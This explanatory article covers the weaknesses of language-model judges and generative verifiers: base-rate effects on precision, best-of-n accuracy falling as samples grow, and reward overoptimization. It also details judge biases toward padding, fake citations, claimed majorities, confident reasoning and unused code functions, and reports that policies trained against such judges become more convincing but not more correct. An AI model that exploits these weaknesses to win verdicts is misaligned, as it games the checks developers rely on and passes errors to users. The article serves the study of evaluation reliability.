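# How persuasive wrong answers fool language-model judges and generative verifiers

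## Judges, generative verifiers and the ways they select an answer

Language models now do much of the marking of other language models' work. A developer shows one model, usually called a judge, a question and one or two answers from another model (the generator). The judge is asked whether an answer is right, how good it is, or which of two answers is better. Judges are cheap and fast, and on many tasks they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. But their mistakes follow a pattern. A judge may accept a wrong answer that is long, confident or well argued when it would have rejected the same answer in a barer form. Developers use judges' verdicts to decide which answers to keep and which behaviour to reinforce, so this pattern can carry over into the systems they build.

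*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, was asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. It answered "Amanda Kessel", but the correct answer is Lisa Stelly. Weaker judges rejected the wrong name when they saw it alone and accepted it when they also saw Qwen3-8B's reasoning. That reasoning contains no evidence. It includes the wrong album for the song, a guess that the girl may have been a fan who took part in the shoot, and the name itself, stated as a belief and then repeated after a pause to "make sure". But each step follows smoothly from the one before, which was enough to persuade those judges.

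### What goes into a judge and what comes out

Tu and colleagues write a judge in its simplest form as a function, $\hat{y} = J(q, a)$, where $q$ is the question, $a$ is the candidate answer, and $\hat{y}$ is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. If the judge also receives the generator's reasoning $r$, the function becomes $J(q, a, r)$. In the Amanda Kessel example, adding $r$ changes the output from 0 to 1 for the same $q$ and $a$.

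Most set-ups also tell the judge what to look for (correctness, helpfulness, clarity), and they may ask for a score or a preference instead of a plain yes or no. A common form of scoring is to rate a single answer from 1 to 10. Accept-or-reject judging is scoring with only two possible scores, and a developer can reduce any finer scale to it by picking a cut-off. In pairwise judging, the judge reads two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. In *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) add a listwise form, in which the judge ranks a whole set of answers together. They also note that a judge's output often includes an explanation of the verdict, and sometimes advice on how to improve the answer.

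These forms aren't quite interchangeable. A judge can give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, and then prefer B when comparing the two directly. Pairwise verdicts also depend on which answer comes first. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. Newer judges do better, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in its panel, still changes 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap. The standard precaution is to run both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

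A developer can run any of these forms with or without a reference answer. A judge with a reference mostly has to decide whether two answers match, while a judge without one has to work out whether the candidate answer is right, relying partly on the candidate's own wording. Zheng and colleagues tested the difference on ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, for 20 judgments in all. GPT-4 passed an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20 under the default prompt. The failures fell to 6 when it was instructed to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference answer.

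The reference in that test was GPT-4's own answer, written before it saw the candidates. So GPT-4 could evidently solve most of these problems, and seeing the candidates misled it. It also solved a logic puzzle about the prices of oranges, apples and bananas when given only the question, but as a judge it then called two wrong solutions "accurate". Ten questions is a tiny sample and the model is old, but a model can clearly solve a problem and still misjudge solutions to it. Persuasive wrong answers can mislead a judge most easily when it has no reference answer. This case also matters most in practice, since a developer who already has the answers has much less need of a judge.

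Judges also differ in how they reach a score. A scalar reward model reads the question and the answer and returns only a number, such as an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. A generative verifier gives its verdict as text, usually after writing out its reasoning about the answer. It can still rank answers by a numerical score. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability that the model puts on the word "Yes" at the end of its reasoning.

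### Three uses of a verdict

The simplest use is filtering. A developer samples many answers from a generator, discards the ones the judge rejects and keeps the rest, perhaps to show to users or to train the next model on. Each wrong answer the judge accepts adds one error to the kept set, so the main concern is what share of that set is wrong.

In best-of-n, the developer draws $n$ answers to the same question and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The judge's accuracy on a typical answer therefore matters less than its accuracy on the one it scores highest. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the average gain over a single response rose from 7.8 points at $n = 4$ to 17.2 points at $n = 40$, as graded by a separate, larger model. But a larger $n$ also makes it more likely that the sample includes a wrong answer the judge scores highly.

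The last use of a judge is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The model in training (the policy) writes an answer, the judge scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, repeating this many times. Unlike best-of-n, which only picks from answers the generator already produces, training changes what the policy produces, so the policy can learn to routinely make errors that the judge misses.

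### Why developers use model judges at all

A program can check answers to arithmetic or multiple-choice questions against a key, and it can check a lot of code by running tests. Much of what people want from language models can't be checked this way. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) looked at feedback that models wrote on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Tests can show that a student's program fails, but not whether a paragraph explaining the mistake is right, and many different paragraphs could be right. People can judge the feedback, but labelling it for five models took an estimated 200 person-hours. That is too slow for comparing a new model every few weeks or scoring every answer in a training run.

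The evidence that made model judges popular dates from 2023 and involves models that are now several generations old. Zheng and colleagues collected human votes in two ways. For MT-Bench, they wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding. They then had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. Chatbot Arena was a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better reply. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month, and the researchers used a sample of 3,000.

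On MT-Bench, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Random voting would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. On the Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with humans 87% of the time without ties. A model judge seemed to represent a person's preferences about as well as another person did, at far lower cost, and it also explained its choices in writing.

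The voters chose the answer they preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer, so agreement with them doesn't show that the judge picked the correct one. Agreement also depended on how evenly matched the two models were, rising from about 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. The average therefore partly reflects how many lopsided pairs the test contained.

Later work gives more reasons not to treat a judge's agreement with human raters, or its consistency across runs, as proof of quality. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) documents judges that give almost exactly the same verdicts on a second run but have a severe bias towards one position. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows that even when a judge agrees very closely with human raters, a standard significance test based on its judgments can report differences between systems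 that don't exist.

### Counting a judge's errors

To know what a judge lets through, one has to count its verdicts on correct answers and on wrong answers separately. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 answers, of which 925 are correct:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 888 | 37 | 925 |
| Wrong answers | 57 | 18 | 75 |
| Total | 945 | 55 | 1,000 |

- The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts: 888/925, or 96%.
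- The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects: 18/75, or 24%.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts: 57/75, or 76%. It always equals one minus the true negative rate.
- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct: 888/945, or 94%.

The counts are illustrative, but the rates are realistic. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge programming feedback, only about 7.5% of which was invalid. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

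The judge in the table is right on 906 of 1,000 answers, an accuracy of 90.6%. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would score 92.5%. The first judge's accuracy is high because nearly all the answers are correct, and it is good at accepting correct answers.

Precision has the same dependence. Writing $p$ for the share of answers that are correct,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

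where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Now give the same judge harder questions, on which the generator gets only 100 answers in 1,000 right. It accepts 96 correct answers and 684 wrong ones. Precision drops from 94% to about 12%, and accuracy to 31%, although the judge hasn't changed at all. (This assumes that its two rates carry over to the harder questions. They may well not, and wrong answers to hard questions could easily be more difficult to reject.)

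For this reason Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend that developers compare judges by the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which doesn't depend on the mix of answers. This average is 60% for the judge in the table and 50% for coin-flipping. They also show that the difference between two generators' success rates, as measured by a judge, is the real difference multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. That multiplier is 0.20 here, so two generators whose real success rates are 10 points apart would look 2 points apart.

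Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while a judge's errors change. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges questions about images and showed them the same candidate answers with and without an explanation. The explanations cut the average true negative rate from 42.4% to between 28.6% and 29.9%, depending on the type of explanation, but average accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%. The explanations made the judges more likely to accept any answer, so they accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, and the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy even rose while it caught fewer errors. The two kinds of error don't cancel out in a filter or a training run, because rejecting a correct answer wastes a sample, while accepting a wrong one passes the error on.

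Even the true negative rate is an average, so it doesn't show which wrong answers a judge accepts. Two judges could each accept 30% of wrong answers, one at random and the other accepting exactly the 30% that come with a confident explanation. Their rates on a fixed test set would be identical. But if they were used as a reward, a policy could raise its score with the second judge by making its explanations sound confident, while changing its wording wouldn't help with the first.

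### Errors that happen to persuade, and answers that training has shaped

Qwen3-8B writes fluent reasoning whether or not its conclusion is right, and in the Amanda Kessel answer that fluency happened to persuade the judge, though nobody had designed it to. Any capable generator produces errors like this in its ordinary output. They also seem to need no special rhetoric to persuade. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points when a model was asked only to explain why the candidate answer was correct, and by 12.5 points when the same model argued for the answer using a catalogue of 41 persuasion techniques.

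Training against a judge can also produce persuasive wrong answers. If the judge accepts wrong answers written in a certain way, the policy is rewarded for writing that way and will do it more often. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) finds that policies trained against a reference-free judge become more convincing but not more correct. It finds the same pattern in best-of-16 selection on programming problems, which involves no training. There, selection picks out errors that happen to be persuasive, so the answers that reach the user are more persuasive than the generator's average output.

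Neither route requires an intent to deceive. A generator can write a fluent wrong answer without representing the judge or the fact that the answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common regardless of why it scores well, just as a student whose teacher rewards long essays may start writing them without deciding to fool anyone.

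## Why choosing among many samples favours the errors a judge misses

Drawing more samples raises the chance of getting a correct answer, but also the chance of getting a wrong one whose error the judge misses. Best-of-$n$ can therefore improve at first as $n$ grows and then get worse, even with the same generator and judge.

### Precision when correct answers are rare

The precision formula is an application of Bayes' rule. If a share $p$ of the answers are correct, then $p \cdot \text{TPR}$ of all answers are correct and accepted, $(1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$ are wrong and accepted, and precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two. Take a fairly good judge, with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1:

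| Share of answers correct ($p$) | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.099 | 8% |

The judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 9 here. If the odds start out even, an accepted answer has a 90% chance of being correct, but if they start at 1 to 99, the chance is only about 8%.

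Drawing more answers doesn't get around this. Suppose the developer draws $n$ answers and picks one at random from those the judge accepts, counting it as a failure if the judge accepts none. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the chance of ending up with a correct answer is

$$\text{precision} \times \left(1 - (1-s)^n\right)$$

where $s$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. With $p = 0.1$ and the judge above, $s$ is 0.18. The chance of success is 9% with one answer, 40% with eight and 48% with sixteen, and it can't pass 50% at any $n$. Sixteen answers already include a correct one 81% of the time. Past that point, more sampling makes it likelier that the judge accepts something, but does almost nothing to make the accepted answer right.

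In practice $p$ varies from question to question, and the questions that take many attempts are mostly the ones where $p$ is low. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers a verifier that accepts every correct answer and a fixed share of wrong ones. It proves that the expected probability that the first accepted answer is a false positive rises with the number of attempts $n$ needed to get it, and approaches 1 as $n$ grows. This is because each rejection is evidence that the generator is bad at the problem, which lowers the estimate of $p$ and with it the precision.

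The researchers also tested the prediction. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each maths problem, and a program compared the final answers with a key. They then sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail, and drew 100 solutions that had passed at random from each group. Three people with maths PhDs checked these solutions without knowing which group each came from. Two language models checked 1,000 solutions per group.

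| Share of approved solutions found wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

Since the program checked only final answers, the wrong solutions include ones that reach the right number through faulty reasoning. With 100 solutions per group, the increase from 28% to 35% could easily be chance, but the increase from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance. Falling precision may not be the whole explanation, though. The proof assumes that the verifier's false positive rate is constant, and harder problems may also lead to more lucky guesses, which would produce the same pattern.

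The model judges found the same upward trend, but only about a quarter to a half as many errors as the people did. A developer who audited this set with one of these judges would greatly underestimate the number of errors in it.

### When the highest score wins

Best-of-n selects the answer the judge scores highest. Suppose that on some question a share $w$ of the generator's answers are persuasive errors, which the judge scores above everything else. A share $c$ are correct, and the rest are ordinary errors, which the judge scores lowest.

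Best-of-n then returns a correct answer exactly when the $n$ samples contain no persuasive error and at least one correct answer. The chance that they contain no persuasive error is $(1-w)^n$. This includes the cases where every sample is an ordinary error, which have probability $(1-w-c)^n$ and have to come off:

$$\text{accuracy}(n) = (1-w)^n - (1-w-c)^n$$

(This is a special case of a formula that Iyengar proves for any judge whose scores fall into ordered bins.) With $c = 0.30$ and $w = 0.02$, best-of-n returns:

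| $n$ | Correct answer | Persuasive error | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| 8 | 80.5% | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 86.7% | 0.0% |

Accuracy peaks at $n = 8$ and falls below 30% by $n = 60$, even though the 60 samples contain about 18 correct answers on average. At $n = 60$, the developer would do better to take the first answer without using the judge.

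This judge is excellent by ordinary standards. It prefers a random correct answer to a random wrong one 97% of the time, because only 2 in every 70 wrong answers are persuasive. But high average accuracy doesn't limit how often selection goes wrong. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about agents that revise themselves and keep the revisions a judge approves. If a bad revision has three independent chances to pass, at 1/4 each, it passes at least once with probability 37/64, or 58%.

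The numbers in the table are illustrative. The fall in accuracy assumes that the generator sometimes writes a persuasive error on this question and that the judge ranks such an error above every correct answer. Making these errors rarer only postpones the fall. With $w = 0.002$, accuracy peaks at about 97% near $n = 14$, then falls to 82% at $n = 100$ and about 14% at $n = 1{,}000$.

Relaxing the assumption about ranking changes the result much more. Suppose half of the correct answers get the same top score as the persuasive errors, and the developer breaks ties at random. The top group is then 15 parts correct to 2 parts wrong, and accuracy levels off at 15/17, or 88%. Iyengar proves that, in general, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those that get the highest score the judge ever gives as $n$ grows. A judge that marks out of 10 and gives many 10s will usually give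 the top score to both correct and wrong answers.

Benchmark averages can hide this. Accuracy keeps rising with $n$ on questions where the generator never writes a persuasive error, so the overall curve may flatten or dip slightly while accuracy on some questions goes to zero.

A developer has to measure whether the answers a judge scores highest are more reliable than the answers it accepts in general. Iyengar compared the two on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using Weaver, a score that combines many weaker verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, keeping the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy, against about 81% for picking among answers that a model judge accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, keeping the answer with the highest Weaver score gave about 43%, against 46–49% for a single call to a model judge.

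### From observed declines to an explanation

Researchers saw this kind of decline well before they could predict when it would happen. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 models write many solutions to each grade-school maths problem and kept the one that a trained verifier ranked highest. They had trained the verifier only on whether each solution reached the right final answer. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions at first, then began to fall as the larger samples included wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

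Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the problem more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people rate so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. Optimising against a proxy eventually lowered the gold score, an effect they called overoptimization. This happened with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and the relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods. Larger policies started from a higher gold score but overoptimised by about the same amount.

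In 2024 Stroebl and colleagues extended the point to code. As Iyengar recounts, they showed that wrong programs that pass the unit tests limit what resampling can achieve, and that the best number of attempts is often small. They also found that more accurate models had higher false positive rates on those tests. The problem therefore affects any check that passes some wrong answers, not only learned verifiers.

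Earlier work gave no way to predict whether accuracy would keep rising, level off or turn down as $n$ grew. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The outcome depends on the typical scores of correct and wrong answers when $n$ is small, but only on the upper tails of their score distributions when $n$ is large.

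Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. Going from one sample to two helps whenever $\mu_c > \mu_w$. But the highest of $n$ draws from a bell curve sits near $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, so as $n$ grows, whichever curve has the larger spread wins in the end, however low its mean. If correct answers score higher on average and wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises and then falls towards zero. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at around $n^{*}$ samples, where

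$$\ln n^{*} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^{2}$$

This estimate of where the peak lies is rough and very sensitive to the spreads. With means one unit apart and $\sigma_c = 1$, it is about 7 samples if $\sigma_w$ is 1.5 and about 3,000 if $\sigma_w$ is 1.25. A developer who has seen steady gains when testing a judge at $n = 16$ therefore knows little about how it will perform at $n = 1{,}000$.

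If correct answers have the larger spread, or an equal spread and a higher mean, accuracy does approach 100%, but much more slowly than with a perfect judge.

Yano and colleagues scored a collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator, covering maths, formal proofs and programming, with six highly ranked scalar reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers often had the larger variance, which is the pattern that leads to a decline. As $n$ grew, best-of-n accuracy often improved more slowly than the chance that the sample contained a correct answer, and in some settings it levelled off or declined.

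They also tried a stopping rule that needs no answer key. It fits two bell curves to the scores seen so far, treats the higher one as the scores of correct answers, and stops sampling once $n$ passes the estimated $n^{*}$. For the reward model with the most frequent declines, the rule beat plain best-of-n on the cases that declined, with fewer samples. It can't help when persuasive errors are so common on a question that wrong answers score higher on average, because it would treat the wrong answers as the correct ones.

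### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Two judges with the same false positive rate can give very different results when used to choose among many samples, depending on whether their mistakes are random or linked to some feature of the answer.

If the judge's mistakes are random, a wrong answer of any kind has the same chance of being chosen, so the chosen errors resemble the generator's ordinary ones. Some of the extra samples are wasted, but best-of-n never does worse than a single random answer as long as correct answers still tend to score higher than wrong ones. If the judge systematically prefers certain wrong answers, best-of-n can do worse than a single random answer. In the table above, persuasive errors make up 2% of the generator's answers but 87% of the answers best-of-100 returns.

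Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, damaged a verifier on purpose to see what each kind of mistake costs. The generator was OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, which wrote 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The original verifier was a program that checks answers against a key. Hou made noisy versions by flipping a share of its verdicts at random, and a systematically wrong version that only checks whether the response has the required format. Hou then used the verifiers in best-of-32 selection and, separately, as the reward for training the same model:

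| Verifier | Accuracy of best-of-32 | Training gain kept (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 77.2% | 100% (one run) |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 61% and 83% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | not run |
| Format check only | 21.3% | 30% and 16% |

A single random answer was right 20.9% of the time. (The training figures for 30% flips come from an earlier checkpoint and a different set of questions, so they are only roughly comparable.)

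Flipping 10% of verdicts gives a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the same as the judge in the precision example. This noise removed 43% of the possible gain from selection, largely because this small model rarely solves many of the problems, and precision is poor on those. The same noise did no measurable harm in training. If $\epsilon$ is the share of flipped verdicts, a correct answer receives an average reward of $1-\epsilon$ and a wrong one $\epsilon$, so correct answers are still rewarded more, and the individual mistakes average out over the roughly 20,000 answers in a run. Mistakes don't average out this way in best-of-n, because it selects only one answer.

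The format check worked poorly both as a selector and as a reward. Nearly all of the model's answers already had the right format, so selecting answers with the check was no better than choosing at random. Using it as a reward trained the model to produce the format 97% of the time but achieved less than half of the possible gain in accuracy. Averaging doesn't remove a verifier's errors when they are all in the same direction.

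The experiment is limited because the model is tiny by current standards, the exact verifier had only one training run, and Hou's flips, unlike most mistakes by real judges, don't depend on what an answer contains. Iyengar examined eight model judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. The average judge accepted 51% of them. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, at least six of the eight would have accepted about 15% of the answers, but the actual share was a third. Many of these answers fool most judges, so asking again or asking a different judge removes the random part of the error but leaves the shared part.

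Rao and colleagues gave a verifier a systematic flaw by replacing the correct answer with "0" for 20% of the problems in a training set, so that it would approve any solution to those problems that ended in 0. They then built training data from a Llama-3.1-8B model's attempts. The process found a solution matching the false key 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with sixteen. Some of that increase may come from the model learning to answer 0 over several rounds of training, but sampling more attempts also gave it many more chances to produce a wrong answer that the verifier would approve.

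### Agreement across prompts and choices within one

Developers commonly check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a large, mixed set of answers. This can badly overstate how useful the judge will be for best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from every model. A judge can correlate well with the reference by detecting this difference between prompts, even if it is poor at ranking the answers to any one prompt.

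Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates the two by writing the score of answer $i$ to prompt $x$ as

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

where $\mu_x$ is the average score for that prompt and $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ is how far the answer sits above or below it. Adding 20 points to every answer for one prompt changes $\mu_x$, and can change the overall correlation a good deal, but it never changes which answer wins. Only the $\varepsilon$ part matters for selection.

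Landesberg tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each had four candidate answers, three from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger Llama. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the reference was a quality score that came with the dataset. The overall correlation was 0.47, which many teams would consider good enough. Within prompts it was 0.27. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random pick. Measured as

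$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's pick} - \text{random pick}}{\text{best answer} - \text{random pick}}$$

with each term standing for average quality, it captured 21% of the possible gain.

Much of this loss comes from tied scores, not persuasion. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied, and the developer had to break those ties at random. That wastes samples without favouring any kind of error. Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs, although 500 of those pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad answer. But when Landesberg had judges compare all four candidates in pairs under a fixed token budget, they did worse than with separate scores.

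Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 prompts and found the gap in all of them. GPT-5.2 did best, with a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and it recovered 69% of the possible gain. Llama-3.3-70B recovered 19%. The choice of test set matters about as much as the choice of judge. When Landesberg added one deliberately unhelpful answer per prompt to the original GPT-5 test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but GPT-5 was no better at telling the four serious candidates apart.

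A test that compares answers only in pairs can mislead in a similar way. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied judges of research agents, which search for sources over many steps and then write a report with citations. They took records of these agents' work, checked that a chosen passage was sound, and had a language model plant one realistic error in it. Two people verified each edit. A judge passed if it scored the original strictly higher than the damaged copy. None of the 14 judges did this reliably. The best results were 45.7% for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in using tools and 47.5% for errors in the final report.

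The researchers then grouped each original with four to seven damaged copies and checked whether the original scored highest. Accuracy dropped further, especially for the step-by-step records, which are long and hard to compare. Some drop is inevitable, since the whole group counts as a failure if the original loses to even one copy. But a correct answer in best-of-n faces the same difficulty, because it has to outscore every wrong answer, however many are sampled.

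## Length, confident tone and rhetorical appeals

Judges score some wrong answers above correct ones because of features that don't affect correctness, such as length, tone or a flattering remark to the judge. To measure the effect of one feature, researchers change only that feature in an answer and compare the judge's verdicts on the two versions. Both versions are equally correct, so a judge that scored only correctness would give them the same verdict.

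Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built a set of such tests called CALM. The judge first chooses between a better and a worse answer. The researchers then pad the worse answer with filler, add a fake citation to it, or tell the judge that most people prefer it, and ask again. In another test, they rewrite one of the two answers in an emotional tone.

A judge may also change its verdict just because it sees the same prompt a second time, so the researchers measured that as well. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran most of the tests on newer judges and subtracted the effect of a plain repeat. The same subtraction on Ye and colleagues' figures gives the share of verdicts that each change reversed beyond chance, in percentage points:

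| Judge | Padding | Fake citation | Claimed majority | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 24 | 22 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 1 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 14 | 13 | 30 |
| GLM-4 | 8 | 9 | 19 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 | 5 | 5 | 31 | 34 |
| Qwen2-72B | 11 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

Without the subtraction, GPT-4 Turbo would look easy to fool with a fake citation, since it changed 15.4% of its verdicts. But it also changed 14.4% on a plain repeat. Claude 3.5 resisted most of the tests better than the other judges, yet the claimed majority swayed it most. (The citation and majority tests used only 150 questions each, so differences of a few points in those columns mean little.)

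Emotional tone had the largest effect on nearly every judge, but it mostly hurt the answer that used it, so it helps a wrong answer mainly when the correct one is emotional. Lukassen and colleagues found the same bias against emotional answers in typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Judges from 2026 that write text, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were less biased overall.

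Both answers in each pair in CALM's padding test reach the correct result, and the worse one is only less clear. The test therefore shows that padding can make up for a lack of clarity, but it doesn't show whether padding can make up for an error.

### Padding and real completeness

Longer answers are often better because they cover more, so a test of length bias has to add words without adding content. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information and put the rephrased items before the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

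Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used two sets of answer pairs to separate padding from completeness. In 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a short answer from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. In another 25, Soumik cut a thorough answer of about 485 words to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. A judge that favors length would choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that tracks content would do so only in the second.

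| Judge | Preference for the longer answer when the extra text is filler | Share of truncated pairs in which it chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The middle column is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. All five judges recognised completeness, but only the Llama and Gemini models also rewarded filler. Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be chance, because −0.12 on 50 pairs is a net difference of six pairs. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expansion" was shorter than the original and Soumik counted the original as the longer answer, so about a third of the pairs don't test padding.

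The preference can also change with the prompt. When Soumik asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Judges that look at images have the bias too. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), they were even more vulnerable to padding than to the order of the answers.

The results above don't involve wrong answers, but in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on programs known to be correct or incorrect. They took the programs from beginners' programming contests and added functions that are never called, which make a program longer without changing what it does. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 63.5% of the incorrect Python programs in their original form, 56.8% with one unused function and 46.7% with eight. It accepted 79.7% of the correct ones in their original form and 89.3% with eight unused functions, so enough padding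 made it more lenient towards both correct and incorrect programs. Across several judges and programming languages, adding a single function didn't shift verdicts in a consistent direction.

### Correcting a win rate for length

Leaderboards can correct for length after judging. In AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Developers could raise this win rate by making their models write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long.

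As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(\theta + \phi \Delta + \psi_x)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is, $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the verdict, and $\psi_x$ is the effect of instruction $x$. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

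Suppose $\theta$ and $\psi_x$ are zero, $\phi$ is 0.5 per 100 words, and the model always writes 200 words more than the baseline. The model wins 73% of its comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%. Correcting for length raised the real leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

The regression doesn't separate padding from completeness. If a model's longer answers win because they cover more, the correction removes some of that real advantage along with the effect of padding. If a model almost always writes far more than the baseline, the data contain few comparisons at equal length, so the corrected estimate is an extrapolation.

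The correction also adjusts only the average and leaves each verdict unchanged, so best-of-n selection or a training run that uses the raw verdicts will still favour long answers. Chatbot Arena measures voters' preferences, so the closer match with it does not show that the corrected scores track correctness.

For training, fixing the reward model itself makes more sense. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models prefer a concise good answer to a verbose bad one. Policies trained with reward models that did better on this test had win rates that fell less under length control.

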